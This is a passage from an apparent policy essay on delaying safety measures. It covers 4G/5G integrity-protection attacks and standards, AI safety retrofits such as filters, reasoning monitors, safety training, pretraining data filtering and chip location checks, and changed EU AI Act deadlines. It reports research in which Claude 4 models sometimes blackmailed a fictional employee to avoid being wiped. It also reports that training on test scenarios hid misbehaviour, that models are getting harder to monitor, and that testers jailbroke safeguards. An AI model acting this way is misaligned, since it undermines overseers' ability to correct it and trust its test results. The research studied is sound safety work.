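The second attack, described by Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues in *IMP4GT* (2020), was more powerful. It combined the missing check with the fact that phone software normally answers certain network messages by sending part of their contents back. This let the relay read the victim's data packets and create new ones in the victim's name.

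In one test, the researchers opened a customer page on which the operator recognizes subscribers by their connection alone. An attacker might use such a page to see the victim's phone number or buy a data package at the victim's expense. The connection was slow, taking four seconds to load a small page, but fast enough to make a purchase. In another test, the researchers bypassed the operator's firewall and connected directly to an app they had installed on the phone.

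The attack cannot read private email, place phone calls or break the separate encryption that most websites and apps use. The researchers again used a shielding box, and they answer "Probably not!" to ordinary users who wonder if they are affected.

#### Protection from websites and apps

Most of the interim protection came from outside the phone network. A correctly configured HTTPS website proves its identity to the browser, so the browser would detect a fake site if aLTEr redirected the phone to one. This protection was substantial and may have made the gap in 4G seem less urgent.

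It was less effective against IMP4GT, because an operator that identifies customers by their connection does not ask for further proof of identity. The police could also trace an attacker's illegal activity to the victim's connection and investigate the victim. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends a phone's traffic through a protected channel, helps only partly, because the phone makes some connections before the VPN starts.

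#### What the attacks can and cannot establish

The experiments showed that someone could exploit the gap on a live network with an unmodified phone, which an operator could reasonably have doubted before.

The laboratory experiments cannot show how much harm the delay caused, because they don't measure how many criminals or spies used such attacks or how much damage each one did. The relay follows the network's rules and is hard to detect, so the absence of known victims is weak evidence of safety.

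The danger can also be greater than a first experiment shows. The aLTEr attack could only redirect traffic, but within about two years the same team used the same gap to impersonate a customer. A standards body that judges the risk of waiting by the best attack known today is assuming that attackers will not improve.

### How 5G added the protection in stages

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the standards body for mobile networks, publishes its specifications in numbered releases, which normally take 15 to 24 months each. According to Ben Henda (2020), in *Overview on the Security in 5G Phase 2*, 3GPP realized early on that it could not fit everything planned for 5G into one release. It therefore put the foundations in Release 15, finished in 2018, and left further uses, such as factory equipment and connected vehicles, for Release 16.

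The researchers reported aLTEr to the industry in March 2018, while 3GPP was still working on Release 15. 3GPP's security group replied that the design of 5G was "in reasonable shape in respect of this attack", but acknowledged that early equipment might have limited support for the protection.

Release 15 introduced integrity protection for users' data but required phones to support it only up to 64 kilobits per second. At that speed, a three-megabyte photo takes over six minutes to send. 5G is designed to reach up to 20 gigabits per second, about 300,000 times as fast. A phone that met only the minimum could protect readings from a small sensor but not ordinary browsing.

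#### The dispute over processing cost

In 2020, Deutsche Telekom led an effort to require the protection at full speed in Release 16. *Decision on Mandatory Full-Rate Integrity Protection* (Rupprecht, 2020) describes the company's proposal and the objections to it. Supporters included the operators AT&T, Telefónica and Vodafone, and the manufacturers Broadcom, Huawei and HiSilicon. Opponents had blocked earlier attempts by arguing that the protection would use a lot of processing power and slow phones down.

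This objection was plausible, since a phone has to calculate a tag for every packet it sends or receives. But according to Deutsche Telekom, the manufacturers had provided no figures despite several requests. Other manufacturers' support also suggested that the problem was solvable.

Qualcomm and Samsung had focused on narrower measures for two types of message involved in the attacks. 3GPP put these in an "informative annex", which manufacturers can ignore and still comply with the standard. Deutsche Telekom's paper noted that such annexes are hardly ever implemented. Rupprecht added that the attack would work even with those measures in place.

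#### Release 16 as the last good chance

Rupprecht argued that 3GPP had to act in Release 16 because backward compatibility would weaken any later fix. Once people own millions of phones without full-speed protection, operators have to keep serving those phones. A later release can set stricter requirements for new phones, but an attacker can still target the old ones.

At a meeting that ended on 3 July 2020, 3GPP decided that Release 16 phones must support integrity protection at any data speed they can reach when they connect to a "standalone" network, which uses 5G equipment throughout. 3GPP's *LS on mandatory support of full rate user plane integrity protection* (2020) says its working groups had discussed the subject since August 2019. It also cites the threat that researchers had published in February 2020, when IMP4GT appeared. The second attack therefore seems to have helped settle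 an argument that remained open after the first.

The timing limited the damage, because few standalone networks existed yet. *European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 22 of more than 176 commercial 5G networks were standalone at the end of 2021. But manufacturers had been selling phones built to Release 15, and the standard had to accommodate them. A phone reports to the network the highest speed at which it can protect data. Release 16 phones for standalone networks must report "full rate", but the network still has to accept "64 kilobits per second" from older phones.

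An operator has three settings, which 3GPP's *PDU Session User Plane Security* calls "required", "preferred" and "not needed". Suppose a fifth of an operator's customers have phones that cannot protect data at full speed. Requiring protection for all browsing would end those customers' normal data service, while setting it to "preferred" would keep them connected without protection. The problem shrinks as people replace their phones, but a connected electricity meter may stay in place much longer.

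Standards for AI agents could lead to similar lock-in. A company that wants its agent to work with thousands of outside tools may have to accept some that follow an older, less secure edition of the standard.

#### Retrofitting the protection to 4G

The protection in Release 16 did not cover most of the 5G networks then in use. These "non-standalone" networks add 5G radio to a 4G core, the central equipment that manages connections. In Release 17, 3GPP extended the protection to networks with a 4G core. Ericsson's *5G Release 17* describes this as a rare case of a 5G improvement being brought back to 4G.

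The engineers needed a way for a phone to signal to an older network that it supported the protection. They used a bit that earlier designers had reserved in an existing message for a future security algorithm. Older equipment already forwarded this bit unchanged, so nobody had to upgrade every device along the route. Operators can also set a policy at the base station, which lets them use the protection where they have upgraded the radio equipment but not the core.

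The aLTEr researchers thought a change to the 4G specification was probably not feasible because every device would need an update. 3GPP did write the change into Release 17, but a connection is protected only if the phone and the base station support it and the operator turns it on. The researchers' concern about the cost of updating devices therefore still applies. The spare bit made the retrofit easier, but some AI safety measures may have nothing similar to build on.

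### Mandatory support and optional use

Release 16 requires phones to be capable of full-speed integrity protection, but operators do not have to use it. iTecSpec's *Security requirements and features*, which reproduces part of the 5G security specification, says integrity protection of users' data is "optional to use". A note explains that the tags make packets larger and increase the processing load on the phone and the base station. Integrity protection of signalling is mandatory to use, with some exceptions.

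Requiring support for the protection but not its use is like requiring every patient-lifting robot to contain a pressure sensor but letting each hospital decide whether to switch it on. The requirement is still valuable, because switching on an installed sensor is much cheaper than fitting one later. In *5G with Mandatory Full-Rate Integrity Protection (to support)!* (2020), Rupprecht called the decision a big step and argued that it also obliged operators to enable the protection. The operators' trade association, the GSMA, had unanimously agreed that phones and networks should support it as soon as possible, "regardless of the potential performance drawbacks".

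#### How many operators switch it on

The published measurements are small and several years old. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, tested the standalone networks of three Chinese operators in Beijing over three days. None had switched on integrity protection for users' data, and two had not encrypted it either.

The researchers used one phone model, the Samsung S20, which went on sale in early 2020, before 3GPP had finished Release 16. It may have supported the protection only at the reduced speed, so the operators might have treated a newer phone differently. But such a limit would not explain the missing encryption, which suggests that at least two of the operators were leaving optional protections off.

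Lasierra and colleagues tested two operators in six Spanish cities and found that encryption was on almost everywhere but integrity protection for users' data was "completely missing". Every network they found still used a 4G core, and 3GPP had only recently extended integrity protection for users' data to networks with a 4G core. The study therefore shows that customers were exposed, but not that the operators had refused to use an available protection.

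Neither study can show what operators do in late 2026. More recent figures on the networks suggest many customers still depend on the Release 17 retrofit. Analysys Mason's *The number of 5G SA launches reached record levels in 2025* counts 384 commercial launches of non-standalone networks and 85 of standalone ones by January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Global 5G standalone dynamic shifts from coverage to capability*, only 17.6% of 5G speed tests worldwide ran on a standalone network in the last quarter of 2025, up from 16.2% a year earlier. People who run speed tests may not be typical customers, but the slow growth suggests the transition to standalone networks will take years.

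#### What the protection costs in practice

Three years after the dispute, *BigMac* (Heijligenberg, Knips and colleagues, 2023) supplied some of the missing figures. Rupprecht, an advocate of the measure, was one of the researchers. The team first ran the three standard methods of calculating tags on a laptop, without special hardware. The fastest took 30 microseconds to process the largest possible packet, and the slowest took 849. The slowest could handle only about 5 megabytes per second, but the team measured 18 megabytes per second on a commercial network. The manufacturers' concern therefore had some basis, at least for a basic software version of the slowest method.

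The difference between the methods disappeared in tests on real phones. The team connected two Release 16 phones to a laboratory 5G network and compared connections with and without the protection. The protection caused a small but measurable delay with every method, and had no significant effect on download speed. Most people would probably never notice the delay, but it might affect a factory that controls machines by radio.

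The researchers could not determine how the protection affects battery life, because they couldn't separate its effect from everything else that drains a phone. The test also used only one base station with little traffic, so it does not show how much the protection would burden an operator with thousands of busy ones.

*Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) later measured delays between a phone and the core network and found no measurable advantage in using integrity protection without encryption.

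Even a small loss of speed may discourage operators from switching on integrity protection, because customers can compare networks by speed but cannot easily see whether their data is protected. This is a reason for a standard or a regulator to require operators to use integrity protection as well as support it, once enough phones can comply. A less drastic option would be to make operators publish which setting they use.

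### Plans for 6G

3GPP still allows 5G networks to support the protection without using it. Its latest specification, for Release 20, offers the same three settings. The next opportunity to change the basic design is 6G, and 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) was still an unapproved draft in February 2026.

A separate 3GPP study considers authenticated encryption, which encrypts data and protects its integrity in a single operation. The aLTEr researchers had recommended it for users' data. If 6G always used it, an operator could no longer encrypt data without also protecting it against changes.

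That outcome is not certain. 3GPP's *TR 33.771 V0.01.01* (2025) also covers how phones and networks would negotiate "encryption and/or integrity protection", which could let operators switch off one of them. It also covers how the new algorithms would coexist with older systems, so backward compatibility could again limit how quickly the protection spreads. 3GPP's *TR 33.771 V0.3.0* (February 2026) lists 22 candidate solutions but has only a placeholder for the conclusion.

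Some manufacturers want 6G to protect more than users' data. In *Reinforced access stratum security for 6G*, Nokia points out that 5G has no security on the layer that shares out radio capacity among phones, and proposes adding it in 6G. If 3GPP leaves this protection out of the first 6G release and tries to add it later, it will face the same problem with older phones.

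## Experiments on which AI safety measures can be added later

Whether AI developers can retrofit a safety measure depends mainly on where it goes in the making of an AI system.

A developer makes a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict a very large collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Later training on far fewer examples turns it into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse. The developer then deploys the model, often with separate software that checks requests and answers. All of this runs on specialized chips.

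| Where the measure goes | Example | Adding it later | What a late addition misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the deployed model | A filter that blocks dangerous answers | Possible without changing the model | Copies on other people's computers |
| Later training | Lessons in when to refuse | Possible by training the model further | Copies on other people's computers |
| First training data | Removing texts about dangerous biology | Requires training a new model | Every model already trained |
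| Chip | A check on where the chip is | Possible by software update for some checks; others need a new chip | Chips whose owners refuse the update, or all existing chips |

Measures that are easiest to add late also tend to be the easiest to remove, so a developer that postpones the harder ones may have to rely on weak substitutes in the meantime.

### Filters and monitors around the model

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can put a new filter in front of the model and protect all its customers the day the filter is ready. Postponing the filter therefore leaves them exposed only during the delay.

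These protections can improve quickly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's testers searching for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one model generation and the next, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is still not long for a determined attacker, and the testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. The comparison covers whole products, so it cannot separate the effect of better filters from that of better training.

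Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same institute, found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

The conditions a measure depends on can therefore disappear while it is postponed. The patient-lifting robot's pressure sensor will work as well in 2031 as in 2029, because the robot's arms will still press on patients in the same way. But suppose a committee decides in 2026 that developers must monitor models' written reasoning from 2031. If models by then do most of their thinking without writing it down, companies could install the monitor on time and catch very little. The interim protection would have to keep models' reasoning readable as well as guard against the danger itself.

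The committee could instead require a result, such as catching a certain share of harmful actions, and leave the method open. That only helps if some other method works. One candidate is to inspect the model's internal activity directly, which Jack Lindsey, who works on this at Anthropic, considers more urgent as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes these techniques as something to improve and evaluate as well as deploy, so a regulator could not yet treat them as a finished replacement.

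### Later training

Further training is also a practical way for developers to add safety measures to any existing model they still control. It is harder to establish whether its effects carry over to situations that the training did not include.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models failed some safety tests. In one test, a model working for a fictional company reads that an employee plans to wipe it and finds evidence that the employee is having an affair. The Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail the employee.

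The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, which had been enough for the previous generation because people mostly used those models for chatting. Claude 4 could also use tools and act on its own, which this training did not fully cover.

#### Which lessons carried over

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the test. Its average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

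In a quite different set of lessons, a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI never has to act. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

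The advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on test-like scenarios improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior on other measures. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

This is a problem for any standard that treats an unfinished measure as complete once products pass a published test. A developer that trained on the test could honestly report a near-zero score and still have an unsafe model. Anthropic's models suggest this can happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.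 A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them between model generations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, on smaller models, the benefit of the documents lasted through a later round of training.

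#### Whether they carry over to the next model

A direct test of transfer would apply one method, unchanged, to several successive models and measure the effect each time. The available studies approximate this test in different ways, and their results disagree.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an attempt to apply another group's method to a different model. Tice and colleagues had found that training a model on stories of AIs making good or bad choices could make it behave better or worse. The OpenAI researchers made three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, one on the same number about AIs that chose badly, and one on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

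On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had reported. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the version trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same. On one chat test, the version trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

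OpenAI's result may differ from Anthropic's partly because of the training that followed the documents. In Anthropic's experiment, the later training itself taught the models to avoid harm, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Early lessons may last only if later training reinforces them. The documents also differed, and the OpenAI researchers say that other kinds of document, or more of them, might work better.

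Anthropic reported a more encouraging result from an experiment in which AI agents searched for ways to reduce failures such as deception. The best method they found for deception stayed effective on a model 4.5 times as large. But a new generation of models is usually trained and used in new ways as well as being larger, and a new use exposed the gap in Claude 4.

Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every main Claude model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. Lindsey is less optimistic about safety training as a whole, writing that it often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two views are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training transferred badly. Together, the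 two views suggest that the successes are not yet typical.

Gan's main scenario assumes that all safety knowledge stays useful. These experiments suggest that this is optimistic for training methods, but they don't show what percentage would be more realistic. Developers should probably retest a safety method on each new model instead of counting it as finished because it worked on the last one.

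### Filtering what a model first learns

Later training may teach a model not to reveal dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge usually remains in the model. A developer can instead remove the relevant texts from the training data. This has to happen before the model learns from them, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a subject from a model that has already learned it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small by the standards of leading developers.

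The researchers began with a list of terms that appear often in papers on risky biology. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main collection. For the last part of training, they used a less strict version that passed such documents to a small AI classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the list of options and scored each answer separately. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated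 subjects.

#### How long the protection lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after initial training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, can be added to a finished model. It scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Before any retraining, it worked about as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biology. A company that adapted a model with circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by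 accident.

Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 of computing at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material is a greater obstacle. The collection they used and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They also warn that a better-designed attack might succeed sooner.

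#### What filtering did not prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, it answered about as well as an unfiltered one. This matters for AI agents, which can search the web for missing information. However, a person who can find the passage may not need much help from the model.

Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, so the two methods work better together than either does alone. But every combination failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

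Filtering also seems to do little to prevent bad tendencies, as opposed to dangerous knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on any particular document. If so, a developer could filter out a dangerous recipe but not dishonesty. Nobody has published a similar test on a leading model in as much detail, and filtering knowledge may work better on small models because they are less able to infer what was removed.

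#### The cost of deciding too late

Filtering takes little computing power if a developer does it before training. In this experiment, the classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training. To add the same filter afterward, the researchers would have had to retrain the model, which would take about 120 times as much computing power as the filter alone.

This is a problem for rules that use a trigger. Suppose a standard requires filtering the training data once a model shows a dangerous level of biological skill. A developer can measure that skill only after the model has learned the biology, so the requirement would come too late for the model that triggered it, though it could still apply to the next one. For the current model, the developer would have to rely on filters around it and later training, or hold it back. A trigger based on the computing power the developer plans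 to use could take effect before training starts, but it would also cover some models that turned out to be harmless.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a paper from Anthropic, studies a possible compromise in which developers confine risky knowledge to separate modules inside a model and can switch those modules on or off after training. Like the spare bit in 4G, this would let developers postpone a decision if they prepare for it in the original design.

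### Released models that nobody can recall

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. People can then copy the weights and run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, the International AI Safety Report points out that there is no way to withdraw all the existing copies.

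A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version later, but anyone who wants the unprotected model can keep using the old one. Airbag recalls have a somewhat similar problem because some car owners ignore the letter, but most of those owners would like a safe airbag, and their cars eventually wear out.

The earlier robot arithmetic therefore does not apply to these models, because a file can last indefinitely. Most users will probably move to better models within a year or two, so the number running an old one should fall quickly. The few who stay may include people who value it because it lacks a safeguard.

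Any protection for a released model must therefore be ready before release and hard for users to remove. A filter around the model is easy to remove because users can run the model without it. Filtering the pretraining data comes closer to meeting both requirements, at least for dangerous knowledge. A rule-maker could reasonably require this filtering earlier for models that developers plan to release than for models that stay on their servers.

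### Checks on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to evade the restrictions. American lawmakers want exporters to verify that the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Measures for chips are so far mostly proposals, and there is little experimental evidence for them compared with training methods.

In one proposed method, called a "ping", a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away but cannot make it appear closer. The check fails if someone copies the key, or if the owner can make a different chip answer.

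If a chip already has a secure key, a software update might be enough to add this check, but the retrofit would depend on the owner's cooperation. A data center with nothing to hide might install the update, while a smuggler would have good reason not to. If a chip that left the factory with the check doesn't respond, that is a warning sign, but an older chip may be silent only because nobody updated it.

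Designers could build stronger checks into future chips, such as protection against tampering or limits on who may use the chip. These checks should be harder to remove, but they would not affect chips already in use. They could also slow the chip down or create new security weaknesses that a software update might not fix.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether even the simpler check is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster the opposite. Foster, who supports the bill, said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond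 to requests for comment. A public trial on a few thousand chips would be better evidence than either statement.

#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. A House committee approved a version of it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* tracking page. In June, Congressman Bill Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to the annual defense bill.

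That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has two stages. Within a year of the law's passage, the Secretary of Commerce must require some form of check on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The check must use techniques that are feasible when the law passes. Options include pings, inspections at the customer's site, and written assurances from a trusted company.

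In the second stage, the Secretary must assess stronger checks within two years of the law's passage and then once a year for three more years. If an assessment identifies a suitable measure, the Secretary "may" require it within the following two years. The text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or features such as a remote off switch.

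The first stage therefore has a firm date, while the second is carried forward and may never become compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a blogger with no legal background, compares the committee's version with the one from May 2025. The earlier version allowed 180 days for the basic checks instead of a year, and one year for the first assessment instead of two. It also provided that the Secretary "shall" require the stronger checks. Rehman calculates that under the newer schedule the stronger checks might not apply until about four years after the law passes. A measure that the Secretary identified only in the last annual assessment could take seven years.

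Both stages apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so a chip already in a foreign data center is effectively exempt if it stays there. Rehman also points out that the inspections need only be "periodic". If an owner knows when the inspectors are coming, it may have time to hide the evidence.

The longer schedule is defensible if the stronger checks need new hardware, since a rushed design could introduce flaws into every chip that uses it. It is harder to justify for unannounced inspections, which need no new technology.

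The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. The negotiated defense bill, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both houses of Congress still had to hold final votes.

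## How the start dates of AI laws have moved

The EU's AI Act, the world's first comprehensive law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties phased in over the following three years. Most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, which are the Act's most demanding rules, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law came into force and postponed them to December 2027.

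The Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that already needs an outside safety check under other EU laws. The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make sure that people can oversee it.

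### The old and new dates

The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text in the Official Journal, the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, where national governments vote, approved it on 29 June. Some accounts say that lawmakers adopted it earlier, on 29 May. The law is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later instead of the usual 20, because the old deadline was close.

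| What starts | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers, and most of the Act's other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
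| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
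| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers mostly kept the start dates for rules that ban something or apply to a few large developers, but they moved the dates for rules that require companies in many industries to test and document their systems.

EU lawmakers also introduced the ban on sexual images quickly. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. The Parliament's committees added it in March 2026, and it took effect less than nine months later. The ban covers systems designed to produce such images. It also covers other systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards.

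The deadline for systems already on sale to start marking AI-generated content was a compromise. The Commission wanted February 2027, the Parliament's committees wanted November 2026, and the final law set it at December 2026. Providers have little time to retrofit these systems, but doing so is practical when the systems run on the providers' own servers.

Under the amendment, most of the AI Act will no longer apply to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements could be weaker than the AI Act's, or they could be late, in which case machines could go on sale with neither set of rules in place.

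### Why the standards were late

The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It gave CEN and CENELEC, its sister organization for electrical technology, until April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the two organizations also missed.

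By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management, which covers how a company organizes and checks its own work. The others were still in development, so a company that wanted to know how accurate its exam-scoring system had to be had no finished European standard to follow.

Even with the postponement, companies have less time to prepare than first planned. The standards were due in April 2025 and the duties were to start in August 2026, which would have given companies about 15 months. To have 15 months before the new start date of December 2027, they would have needed the standards by early September 2026, but the first one came out a month later.

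The committees' difficulties in defining safe AI explain some of this, but many governments were also late in setting up the national authorities that enforce the duties. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, considers the governments' delays the bigger cause. Caroli points out that the duties can legally apply without the standards, which are voluntary, but cannot work without authorities to enforce them.

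The amending law cites late standards and delays in appointing national enforcement agencies as reasons for the postponement. When standards are late, the Act allows the Commission to write substitutes, called common specifications, but the Commission cannot appoint a country's enforcement agency. National governments therefore helped cause the problem, and they later voted in the Council for more time.

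On Europe's railways, national rules apply wherever a common requirement is missing, but the AI Act has no similar arrangement for missing standards.

### Why lawmakers replaced the trigger with fixed dates

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that companies had enough support, which could mean harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The duties would begin 6 months after that decision for the listed uses and 12 months after it for regulated products. If the Commission made no decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

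If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the duties would have started on 1 September 2027 for a hiring system and on 1 March 2028 for a surgical robot. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for the hiring system, because the backstop date would have come first.

The final law removed the trigger and made the two backstop dates fixed start dates. Compared with the proposal, lawmakers gave up only the chance of an earlier start. That chance was probably small if the Commission waited for the standards, but the Commission could have relied on its own guidelines instead.

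European Parliament committees approved fixed dates by 101 votes to 9. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, says the dates would ensure "predictability and legal certainty". The full Parliament also voted in favour, by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April but reached a deal in early May, SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports.

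Businesses disagreed about the trigger. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, summarizes their positions:

- CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, wanted the fixed dates that lawmakers eventually chose.
- SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start to depend on standards and official guidance.
- Two telecommunications associations wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place.

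Fixed dates are easier to plan for than the trigger, which might have given the maker of a hiring system only six months' notice. Under the trigger, the Commission would also have been judging whether its own preparations were good enough.

The trigger could also have given companies an incentive to delay the standards. Industry experts do much of the work on European standards, so companies could have postponed their own duties, at least until the backstop date, by letting that work drag on. There is no evidence that anyone planned to do this. The telecommunications associations' version would have strengthened the incentive, because it set no clear limit on the delay if the standards never came.

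But if the standards are late again, either the duties will start on the fixed dates without them or lawmakers will have to postpone a second time. The law requires the Commission to explain by 1 August 2027 how the AI Act fits with other product laws, and by 2 September 2027 how companies should monitor systems after selling them. The second date is only three months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the law sets no penalty if the Commission is late.

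The EU also gave the extra time to every company, whether or not it was ready, which weakens the incentive to prepare for the new date. When the US Congress extended the train-control deadline, it made the final extra years depend on each railroad's progress. The EU could similarly have limited the extra time to companies that had, for example, already tested their systems for bias.

Even within the amending law, some dates do not align. Organizations that already inspect products under other EU laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products start. By then, these organizations will need a separate approval under the AI Act, and Europe already has few organizations qualified to do this work.

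### Systems sold before the new dates

A high-risk system that is on the EU market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterward. The exemption covers the whole "type and model", so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the start date can keep selling identical units after it.

Suppose that on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the duties start, a company sells a supermarket chain the first copy of a program that ranks job applicants. In March 2029 a bank buys an identical copy. Both copies are exempt, because only the date of the first sale matters. The company can keep selling the program for years without meeting the Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight.

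In 2030 the company replaces the ranking model with a new one that also scores recorded interviews. This would almost certainly count as a significant change, so the new version would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a formal assessment. If the company had not changed the program, the supermarket and the bank could have kept using it indefinitely.

The rule is stricter for public authorities. If the program is intended for city governments, the company and its customers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The original Act set that date, and the amendment kept it.

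#### What counts as a significant change

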